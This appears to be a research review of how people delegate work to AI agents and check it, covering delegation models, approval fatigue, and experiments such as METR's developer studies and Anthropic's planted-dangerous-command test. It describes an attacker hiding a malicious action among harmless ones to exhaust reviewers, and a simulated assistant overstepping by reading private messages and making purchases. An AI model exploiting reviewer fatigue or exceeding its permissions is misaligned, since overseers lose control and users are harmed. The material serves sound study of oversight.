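Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi say they invented these figures to make the thresholds visible. To show how real data could supply them, they used 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician working alone matched the expert labels on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases, compared with 36.8% for the AI alone and 39.5% for the clinician with the AI's output. The researchers infer that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors and would do better to work alone.

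This is a weak illustration. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, and Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi get a time saving only by subtracting an estimate of the time spent on the interface. They also left out the cases, about 5% of the total, in which a clinician overruled a correct AI answer, because their model assumes that checking never turns a correct result into a wrong one.

### Which tasks the worker keeps

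A worker who checks too poorly to bother chooses between doing the task and delegating it without checking. Delegating lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, and success is worth 14 more to the worker than failure, so the expected loss from delegating is 1.4. The worker keeps a task only if the effort of doing it is less than 1.4. Poor checkers therefore keep the tasks that are easy for them and delegate the laborious ones.

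*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) has the same rule in its model of people who receive advice from an AI. A person accepts the advice unless their own accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than the effort of thinking divided by the stakes.

The conflict of interest is greatest at the limit of 1.4. A worker whose cost is just below the limit does the task, and the employer's value is about 7.1. A worker whose cost is just above it delegates without checking, and the employer's value drops to 4.9, although the worker is almost indifferent between the two options. Unchecked delegation would suit the employer only if the task cost the worker more than about 8.7, but the highest cost in the example is 5.

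So far the handoff has taken no effort, but $C_a$ can also include the effort of specifying the task and providing context. If the handoff takes 1 unit of effort, the poor checker keeps every task that would take them less than 2.4 units to do. This threshold is the break-even length again, measured in effort instead of minutes.

People who are better at checking the AI's work keep fewer tasks for themselves. If the handoff cost is 1, someone with a checking ability of 1 keeps only tasks that cost less than about 1.2. If the handoff cost is zero, they keep none, because the AI's attempt plus their own correction succeeds more often than they do alone.

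The handoff cost doesn't appear in the condition for checking. It affects which tasks workers delegate but not how hard they check them, because they have already spent it by the time they have a result to check. A product that makes delegation easier can therefore lead workers to delegate more tasks without checking each one any harder. For example, suppose a poor checker has a task that costs 2. With a handoff cost of 1, they do it themselves and the employer's value is 6.9. If a better interface removes the handoff cost, they delegate the task unchecked, even though they would have done it better themselves. The worker gains 0.6 and the employer loses 2.0.

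### Better AI, deadlines and mistaken beliefs

A more reliable AI can make the employer worse off. Suppose its success rate rises from 65% to 70%. The poor checker now keeps only tasks that cost less than 0.7, down from 1.4. On a task that costs 1, they switch from doing it themselves to delegating it without checking, and the employer's value falls from 7.2 to 6.2. It doesn't return to 7.2 until the AI succeeds about 74% of the time. For workers who were already delegating without checking, the employer's value rises immediately from 4.9 to 6.2, so the effect on a company depends on how many workers of each kind it has.

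The loss arises only when the AI is worse than the worker. When the AI is at least as good, which is increasingly common, both the worker and the employer are better off with unchecked delegation than with the worker doing the task. They still disagree about how much to check. In the example with a cost of 2.5, even the best checker stops checking when the AI succeeds more than about 94% of the time, while the employer would like some checking up to 99.2%. At 95%, the ideal amount of checking would add only about 0.3 to the employer's value of 12.7. The gain would be much larger if a failure did the employer a hundred times as much harm, as a deleted database might.

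Deadlines have a similar effect. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi give the worker a fixed amount of time or attention to spend on doing tasks and checking them. When the limit is 0.6, a poor checker who would rather do a task that takes 1 no longer has time, so they delegate it without checking and the employer's value falls from 7.2 to 4.9. A good checker only has to reduce their effort from 0.68 to 0.6, which lowers the employer's value by about 0.2. If an employer shortens deadlines because everyone now has AI, the largest losses therefore come from the workers who were right not to use it.

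A worker who thinks the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true figure is 65% delegates as though the AI had improved, but the employer doesn't get the improvement. On the task that costs 1, the employer's value falls to 4.9 instead of 6.2. The worker is also less inclined to check, since the ability needed to make checking worthwhile on the task that costs 2.5 rises from 0.18 to 0.21.

Someone who underestimates the AI keeps more tasks, which avoids some harmful delegation but also misses some that would have helped. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also treats such misjudgement as one factor in whether better AI improves joint work.

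### What an employer can do about it

Training people to check is the obvious remedy. In the model, a worker usually needs a smaller improvement in checking ability than in working speed to reach a required standard. This comparison assumes that a unit of each costs the same, which is hard to interpret. But a little training can leave the employer worse off. For example, a worker with a checking ability of 0.25 does a task with a cost of 1.2 themselves, and the employer's value is 7.1. If training raises their ability to 0.28, checked delegation becomes slightly better for the worker, but the employer's value falls to about 6.4 because the worker still misses about three quarters of the AI's errors. The employer gains from the training only if it raises the worker's ability above about 0.38.

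The employer can also give the worker a larger stake in success. Moving one unit of the benefit from employer to worker leads some people to stop delegating blindly. A poor checker with a task that costs 1.45 goes back to doing it, and the employer's value rises from 4.9 to 6.3. But the bonus changes behavior on only a narrow range of tasks, and the employer pays it on every success. With the best checker in the table, the employer's value falls from 8.5 to 7.8 because it is mostly paying for results it would have had anyway.

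The paper also has a version in which the employer chooses a different bonus for each worker, and it shows gains for many of them. This version assumes an added benefit from "alignment" that grows with the square of the bonus, while the cost of the bonus grows only in proportion. A bigger bonus is therefore always better under the formula as written, so these gains are poor evidence that bonuses work.

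If the employer can see how much effort a worker puts into checking, it can pay for that effort directly. A payment of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the ability needed to make checking worthwhile from 0.18 to 0.14. Paying for effort helps most with mediocre checkers. At an ability of 0.25, on the task that costs 2.5, the employer's value rises from 5.8 to 6.2 after subtracting the payments.

The payment can also backfire, because the worker earns it only on delegated tasks. The worker who was right to do the task that costs 1.2 now delegates and checks it instead, and the employer's value falls from 7.1 to about 6.5.

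For decisions made with AI advice, *When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for doing the task oneself. Such a bonus does better in the main example. With a bonus of 1.2, the poor checker prefers doing the task that costs 2.5 to delegating it, and the employer's value after paying the bonus is about 5.6 instead of 4.9. Workers with an ability of 0.5 or 1 still earn more by delegating and checking, so they continue to do that. But the employer also pays the bonus on all the tasks that people would have kept anyway.

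Getting workers to check by paying them for correct results costs more as AI improves. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend an earlier result by Bastani and Cachon. They prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. In their simplest case, the effort a worker chooses equals the reward for a correct answer multiplied by the AI's error rate. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer has to offer 5 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and almost all of that money goes to answers the AI got right on its own.

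Their solution is for the employer to plant wrong AI answers in a small share of tasks and pay the worker a bonus for catching each one. Effort then equals the share of planted tasks multiplied by the bonus, so planting errors in 5% of tasks with a bonus of 10 gives an effort of 0.5 however good the AI is. The employer has to know the right answers to the planted tasks, and the errors have to look like the AI's own, or workers will learn to recognise them and accept the rest without checking. Both conditions seem manageable for labelling images, the kind of work Yin and colleagues have in mind, but planting a convincing error in a forty-page report or a large code change would take much more work.

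### When asking more often is less safe

So far the worker has chosen how much attention to pay. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) instead models approval fatigue. A program called a guard screens an agent's actions and gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions that score below a threshold and sends the others to a person for approval.

The reviewer's reliability after $\ell$ requests is

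$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big).$$

A reviewer with capacity $C$ catches every dangerous action in the first $C$ requests. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance reaches 20% at the 65th request.

A dangerous action can now get through if the guard allows it without review, or if the guard sends it to a tired reviewer who approves it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. An extra request about a harmless action tires the reviewer even if they answer it correctly, which makes them less reliable on later requests. If 20 dangerous actions follow while the reviewer's reliability is still falling, 0.4 more of them get through on average because of that one request.

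Turan ran this on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, using simple rules to score the clear cases and an AI model to score the others.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
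| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When Turan ignored fatigue and treated a missed danger as 5 to 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to ask the reviewer about almost everything. The only reason to ask less was that reviewers get tired.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it sends 26%, the reviewer doesn't tire until there are about 100 harmless actions. Both figures apply only if the malicious action scores high enough to reach the reviewer, and a guard that sends fewer actions is more likely to let it through without review.

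Turan is clear that this is a model run on scored data, not a study of people. No human reviewed any of the 125 actions for the fatigue result. Turan assumes that reliability declines, so it isn't surprising that asking more does harm beyond some point. Experiments would be needed to show whether real reviewers decline like this.

The levels in the table also don't reflect ordinary use. Turan picked hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous, whereas most of an agent's actions in a working day are harmless. Even the labels are debatable, since Turan had an AI model assign them while playing three kinds of reviewer. It labeled 45 actions safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one.

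Turan takes the idea of a reviewer who tires from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), in which Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues trained a system to divide image classification between an AI and a person. Their simulated person first warms up and then tires. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. If real reviewers also need to warm up, asking them very rarely would make them less accurate, and Turan's formula leaves this out. Zhang and colleagues based the curve on psychological research but, like Turan, simulated the person's errors.

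The number of requests an agent makes is also only a rough guide to how much of a person's attention it uses. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person and can ask for missing information. If an agent can keep working after it asks and withdraw the question once it finds the answer, the best policy is to ask more often, and the total cost still falls. This applies to questions about what the person wants, but not to requests for permission, which an agent can't answer itself if the permission has to come from the person.

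### Tired workers, queues and lost skill

Neither of the two main models includes both incentives and fatigue. Turan's reviewer gets tired, but has no reason to try harder when more is at stake and never recovers by taking a break. The worker in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* responds to incentives but never gets tired, so the hundredth check takes as much effort as the first. Adding fatigue to the second model would probably make workers check less. If fatigue doubled the cost of checking in the example with a cost of 2.5, the ability needed to make checking worthwhile would also double, from 0.18 to 0.36, and many workers who check in the morning would rationally stop by the afternoon.

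Neither model includes the other tasks waiting for the same person. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat a team as a queue in which tasks arrive at random and take up scarce human attention. For one reviewer who receives $\lambda$ tasks an hour, each needing $T$ hours of attention, the average wait before a task gets that attention is

$$W = \frac{\lambda\, E[T^2]}{2\,(1 - \lambda\, E[T])},$$

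where $E$ stands for the average. The square in the numerator means that a few very long tasks lengthen the queue far more than their share of the work would suggest.

Suppose every task takes an hour by hand and one arrives every two hours on average. The average wait is 30 minutes. With AI, each task needs a 15-minute review, but one in 20 contains an error that the review misses and that later takes eight hours to repair. The average attention per task falls from 60 minutes to 39, but the average wait rises to 77 minutes because other tasks wait behind the repairs. If nine tasks arrive every ten hours, AI instead cuts the average wait from 4.5 hours to about 3.8. A team close to overload gains more from the lower average time per task than it loses from the occasional long repair.

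The queue also changes how much checking is rational. Every minute spent reading one result delays all the tasks behind it, so a busy reviewer should check only the riskier results and read even those less thoroughly. Bartolucci and Vivo derive this for a reviewer who aims to minimise the team's total cost. Checking can therefore decline under pressure even when the worker and the employer want the same thing. Adding reviewers or reducing the flow of work would prevent that decline, but better incentives would not.

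The models also hold the worker's abilities fixed. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) instead models a person whose skill grows with practice and fades without it over many similar tasks. The person delegates more whenever the AI has been doing better than they have. They end up either highly skilled and delegating nothing, or delegating everything and having lost the skill. With the default settings, the tipping point between these outcomes is at half of full skill and one third of tasks delegated. Someone who starts slightly below that skill level can perform better at first than if they had never used AI, but worse in the long run. A better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to the low-skill outcome.

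Huang and Vishnoi intend this as a description of possible patterns and did not fit it to data on people. The skill they describe is also the ability to do the task, whereas the employer's value in the delegation model depends mostly on the ability to check it. The two abilities are probably linked, since people learn what a wrong margin looks like by calculating margins. If so, a worker who sensibly delegates and checks today could gradually lose the ability that makes checking worthwhile, and end up delegating without checking.

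## Experiments on doing a task or delegating it

To test whether people keep the tasks they should keep according to the break-even calculation, researchers have to let them choose freely and time both options. Few have done this with an agent. Others have used a chatbot or a simulated tool, which makes the times easier to measure but is less like ordinary work with agents.

### Small tasks in a web application

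*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) used delegAgents, a program the researchers built for managing a website's posts, users and roles. People could make a change through ordinary pages and forms or tell an AI assistant to make it. The assistant ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and after each change the program opened the relevant page so that the person could see the result.

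Seventy-three undergraduates did the same 16 tasks in the same order. The tasks included updating a profile, deleting a post and counting the users of one nationality. Twenty-three students had only the pages and forms. Another 25 also had the assistant and could use it as they liked. The other 25 had both and were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The table gives the averages per task.

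| | Seconds | Clicks | Page changes | Scrolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages and forms only | 48.2 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| Both, free choice | 51.9 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| Both, with instruction to use the assistant | 46.6 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 8.4 |

The instruction cut clicks by 43% compared with the group that had no assistant, but the differences in time were not statistically significant. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in time.

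The averages also mix delegated tasks with tasks that students did by hand. Students with the assistant sent it fewer than 0.4 messages per task on average, which suggests that they did most tasks themselves. Some hardly used it, even in the group with the instruction. The table therefore compares having an assistant with not having one, and the effect of delegating a task could be larger. Dizon and colleagues think clicks still fell so much because one successful request replaces finding, opening and changing a record.

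A task that takes 48 seconds by hand is probably close to the break-even length, since typing a request and waiting for the answer also takes much of a minute. Students lost little time whether or not they used the assistant. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether people respond to time savings, but a useful test of what else affects their choice when the time difference is small.

The risk of an operation didn't seem to affect how much students used the assistant. They sent 0.39 messages per task for both reading and deleting, 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for updating, and these differences were not significant either. The researchers had expected students to use the assistant less for operations that can destroy data. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in messages, and this share hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the instruction.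 They suspect that some people generally trust machines more than others do, but they didn't measure trust.

A count of messages is a crude measure of delegation, because a student might send three messages that only ask questions, or one that tells the assistant to delete a user. The count also doesn't show whether the student looked up the right record before asking the assistant to delete it, or read the page that opened afterwards. Dizon and colleagues point out that people may handle risk by using an assistant more carefully instead of less often. Students also presumably didn't see much danger in deleting a record from a test website.

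The times don't measure checking separately either. The timer for a task stopped when the server received the correct operation, and the next task began immediately, so any time a student spent checking the result counted towards the next task.

### Simple tasks and a chatbot

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, had better measurements of time, but they studied a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, instead of an agent. They wrote 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, half of them easier versions of the other half. For example, participants might have to name one Olympic medalist in the easier version and five in the harder one, or add two numbers instead of seven.

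In the first of three studies, 498 people could choose whether to use the chatbot on each of four tasks. They used it on 47% of tasks overall and 38% of the easy ones. A separate group, who only said what they would prefer, chose AI for 33% of tasks overall and 20% of the easy ones. On five tasks, including adding 27 and 56, almost nobody in that group wanted AI, but between 21% and 54% of the people doing those tasks used it.

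A second study randomly assigned people to work alone or with the chatbot, and asked another group to predict the times. The group predicted that working alone would take 99 seconds, close to the actual 94, but that working with the chatbot would take 43 seconds, when it actually took 86. The predicted saving was therefore 55.7 seconds, while the actual saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to be statistically reliable. On the easy tasks, the chatbot made people ten seconds slower.

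People knew how long the task would take them but underestimated the overhead of delegating it by about half. On average, they spent 49 seconds writing the prompt and 38 seconds reading and using the answer. The overhead is likely to be higher for a task of the same size in real work, because many people in the experiment pasted the instructions straight into the chatbot and none had to supply background of their own.

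*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same error in an experiment with 1,237 participants. For one task, constructing a logical argument modelled on another, people predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes. They took nearly two minutes longer with it, because GPT-4o wrote long answers that were hard to follow. For the harder tasks as a group, however, using the chatbot saved 26 seconds.

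People may have other reasons to use a tool that doesn't save time. In the second study, the chatbot reduced participants' reported effort from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale. Someone who finds spelling corrections tedious might sensibly accept ten extra seconds to avoid them. Saving effort doesn't fully justify the choices in the first study, where people who used the chatbot reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. However, those participants chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

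Practice with the chatbot didn't improve people's judgement about when to use it. In the third study, some people had to do two tasks with the chatbot before choosing whether to use it on two easy ones. They used it on 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had first worked alone, and they were less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues worry that use leads to more use. But they measured the choices within a few minutes of the first tasks, so part of the effect may be inertia that would wear off by the next day.

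Some participants used the chatbot only out of curiosity or to confirm an answer they already had, and the study counted this as use. The researchers also didn't vary how much participants had to gain from working quickly. People with a deadline might be less willing to waste ten seconds.

### Waiting times, error rates and bids

If people don't know how slow or faulty a tool is, telling them should help. In *To Use or Not to Use*, Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) gave 508 people information about a simulated tool's performance and asked them to finish tasks as productively as they could. Each task was to reproduce a picture by coloring in a grid of numbered cells. Participants could do this by hand or use the tool, which filled in the whole grid after a wait but got some cells wrong. They had to find and correct those cells before they could finish, so nobody could delegate without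 checking.

The researchers varied the tool's waiting time and error rate, and checked whether people chose the faster option. People chose well when the tool was both quick and accurate, or both slow and faulty. When it was moderately quick and moderately accurate, too many did the work by hand (the "gulf of impatience"). When it was very good on one measure and poor on the other, such as quick but full of errors, too many used it (the "gulf of overreliance").

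*To Use or Not to Use* also describes people making both mistakes as the waiting time varied, giving up a useful tool too early and waiting too long for a useless one. Part of this could be noise. The optimal choice switches abruptly at the break-even point, so if people compare the options only roughly, some will choose wrongly on each side of it. But noise alone doesn't explain why too many people used a quick, faulty tool. It seems more likely that they noticed the short wait and gave too little weight to the repairs that would follow.

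Participants had to sit in front of the grid while the tool worked. With a coding agent that works unattended, impatience probably matters less and checking matters more.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how much people would pay to delegate. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written descriptions and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and wrote a prompt. Under this procedure, the best bid is exactly what the chance is worth.

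People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21. If the tool succeeded at the rate they had watched, the chance to use it was worth 45 cents to the first group and 25 cents to the second, not counting the effort of writing a prompt. The bids differed by only 6 cents, although the value differed by 20. Disliking writing prompts would lower both bids but wouldn't narrow the gap between them. Participants may have doubted that their own prompts would work as well as the ones they had watched, but the result still suggests they undervalued the reliable tool more than the unreliable one.

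This fits with *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in which people delegated more when they had more confidence in the AI's accuracy. They revised that belief in the right direction as they saw new evidence, but only by about half as much as prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Slow updating matters when agents improve every few months, because people who formed their opinion of agents when models were weaker may keep avoiding them for tasks the current model would do well.

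### Experienced developers in 2025

The best-known measurement of misjudged time comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

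Allowing developers to use AI made their tasks take 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%.

Becker and colleagues labeled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to measure how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and much of the prompting and reading therefore produced code they threw away.

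The effort of explaining context to the AI probably also contributed to the slowdown. Developers were slowed more on tasks they knew well, and they reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. Someone who has worked on a program for five years can do many tasks quickly and has a lot to explain, so they have less to gain from delegating.

When AI was allowed, developers could choose not to use it, but the recordings showed them using it on about 84% of those tasks, even though it slowed them down on average. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer, with or without AI. But like the people in the chatbot experiments, they misjudged how much time the AI would save.

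The result is now dated, because the models were far weaker than today's. It also covers only 16 people, who worked on large, mature projects, and the researchers thought that newer projects or unfamiliar code might show a speedup. The finding about self-assessment is less dated, because it depends more on how well people judge time than on the model.

### Developers who would not work without AI

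METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The experiment had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first experiment. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

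METR considers these figures an unreliable guide because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said in surveys that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and a third developer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

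The missing tasks are the ones on which AI helps most, so the estimates are probably too low. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for half of them and doesn't change the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer keeps half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the measured saving falls to 17%. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

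METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led some developers to refuse regardless of AI. Even so, some turned down $50 an hour for work of their own choosing because they would have had to do half of it without AI. Their refusals show a strong preference for delegating, but not how much time it saved them, since the developers in the first experiment also believed AI had saved them time when it hadn't.

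Agents have also made it harder to measure how much time people spend on a task. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while the agent ran, and then couldn't say how long they had spent on the first task. Timing the task until the agent finishes overstates how long the person worked, and counting only their active minutes relies on their memory.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer hold back selected tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part. Fixed tasks would give cleaner estimates of time saved but would no longer show which tasks developers would choose to delegate.

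Using records of past sessions avoids the refusals. In a separate note, METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the staff actually spent. The author treats this as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. Developers in the second experiment said they attempted different tasks when they had agents, so the transcripts may include work that nobody would have spent hours doing by hand. The transcripts also leave out the tasks people kept for themselves.

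### Why people keep tasks an agent could do

In these experiments, people's errors about time mostly lead them to delegate too much. Such errors may explain why people use a chatbot to add two numbers, but not why someone would bypass an agent that saves time. They also don't fully explain why people delegate too much. None of the experiments corrected people's beliefs about total time and then observed whether they chose differently, and in the coloring experiment people kept making mistakes even though they had information about the tool's performance.

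One reason people keep a task is that they think they do it better than an AI would. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, while an AI designed other games with no human input. Consumers then said what they would pay to play each game. Amateur designers predicted that consumers would pay nine cents more for their games than for the AI's, and professionals from creative industries predicted 17 cents more. In the main study, consumers would pay ten cents more for the AI's games than for the amateurs' (47 cents against 37), and a later group of consumers also preferred the AI's games to the professionals'.

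The designers changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game, before they had played it, but the developers in METR's first experiment kept their mistaken belief after many hours of work. This is probably because the designers could compare the AI's idea with their own, while the developers did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

People may also keep a task because they like it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 87.5% of designers enjoyed the work at least moderately, and 92% would pay to do it rather than skip it, 41 cents on average. But skipping it also meant losing the bonus from consumers' payments, which averaged 37 cents a game, so the willingness to pay could reflect little more than that lost money.

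Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, separated accuracy from enjoyment by giving participants a number for each. The 800 participants played managers who assigned tasks either to an AI or to a human worker, knowing how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the task compared with their other work. Outweighing a ten-point accuracy advantage for the AI took about 30 points of enjoyment when the stakes were low and about 61 when they were high.

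These managers were deciding for an imaginary employee, and using the AI added no overhead. If people make the same choices about their own work, they will keep pleasant tasks even when an agent does them somewhat better, though mostly when mistakes matter little.

In the first of their two studies, which did not mention stakes, Collins and colleagues also found that participants gave more weight to sparing the worker an unpleasant task than to giving them a pleasant one. They note that AI could take over work people enjoy and leave them to monitor its output, which many may dislike. That dislike could make people reluctant to delegate a task and to check it properly once they have.

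## Experiments on whether people catch an agent's errors

To measure how well people check, researchers plant errors among an agent's requests or in its finished work and count how many people stop them. People miss many of these errors. They may be tired after reading many requests, or they may have reasonably decided that errors are too rare to be worth looking for. They may also look and be unable to tell that anything is wrong. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Fewer requests would help a tired reviewer, but someone who can't judge a command needs better information.

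### Older research on automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described people who used to run an industrial process and now watch a machine run it. They lose the practice that kept up their skills, but must still step in when the machine fails, which is when the work is hardest. She also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a source of information for only about half an hour when little happened on it.

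Later researchers used the term automation complacency for people's tendency to monitor a reliable machine less closely. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent when other work competes for their attention. Someone who approves an agent's commands while writing an email is dividing their attention in this way.

Watching a reliable machine less closely can be a sensible use of time, though the word "complacency" makes it sound like a fault. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what a right answer is worth to them. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was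 usually right 80% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

When the AI gave no explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where checking took less work. Highlighting the AI's route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, because people only had to look for where the route crossed a wall. Writing the route out as a list of turns didn't help. When the researchers colored the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody in a group of 15 accepted a wrong suggestion.

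Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. A larger bonus doesn't make anyone better at mazes, so some people must have been able to catch errors when the bonus was 1 cent but not found it worth the effort. This supports the assumption in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* that workers check when it is worth the effort. The finding may not apply to coding agents, though, because most of their requests are harmless, while the AI in the maze experiments was wrong about one time in five.

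### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment in which the error was rare. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew that the study was an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

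143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate stayed the same in longer sessions.

The software blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that the software allowed. This means both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Adding the testers' refusals to the software's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

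These figures don't measure false alarms. A reviewer who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the software blocked in the experiment.

With so many testers, chance could shift the result by only about two percentage points either way. But the experiment differed from ordinary work, and some of the differences suggest that developers would catch more errors in their own projects. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and the maze experiment suggests that people check more when a mistake has worse consequences for them. Developers also know which of their own folders matter. Some testers may have noticed that the command would delete a folder but approved it because the folder existed only for the test. That would hardly be a mistake, but the vendor recorded only whether testers approved the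 command, so it would count as one.

Other differences probably made the dangerous command easier to catch than it would be at work. It was clearly dangerous, whereas a real one may look routine. People who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. One dangerous prompt per session is already rare, but most developers probably see them even less often, so they have less reason to check.

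Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the standard setting, which is a reason for caution about the comparison. Anthropic also designed the software to block dangerous commands, so a test with clear examples suits it well. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe. But he pointed out that the software would still have missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

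People's low catch rate is easier to believe than the exact size of the gap. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

### How much fatigue explains

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses. If the testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start of a session, they would still have caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, instead of 13.6%. In Turan's model of approval fatigue, a rested reviewer catches everything and an exhausted one catches 20%, which is more than the testers caught even at the start.

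Even the fall may have other causes. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another harmless one. By Laplace's rule of succession, a person who began with no idea of the risk should now put it at 1 in 52. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, which would help rule out this second explanation.

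Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared groups who saw different numbers of approval prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or deny all 18 actions. For another group, an AI model let eight requested actions through and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven that went beyond the request.

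The group with fewer prompts approved 46% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. If fatigue were the main problem, the group with fewer prompts should have done better. Eighteen short prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this is weak evidence about a long working day. But there was no sign that people read the remaining prompts more carefully when software removed the harmless ones.

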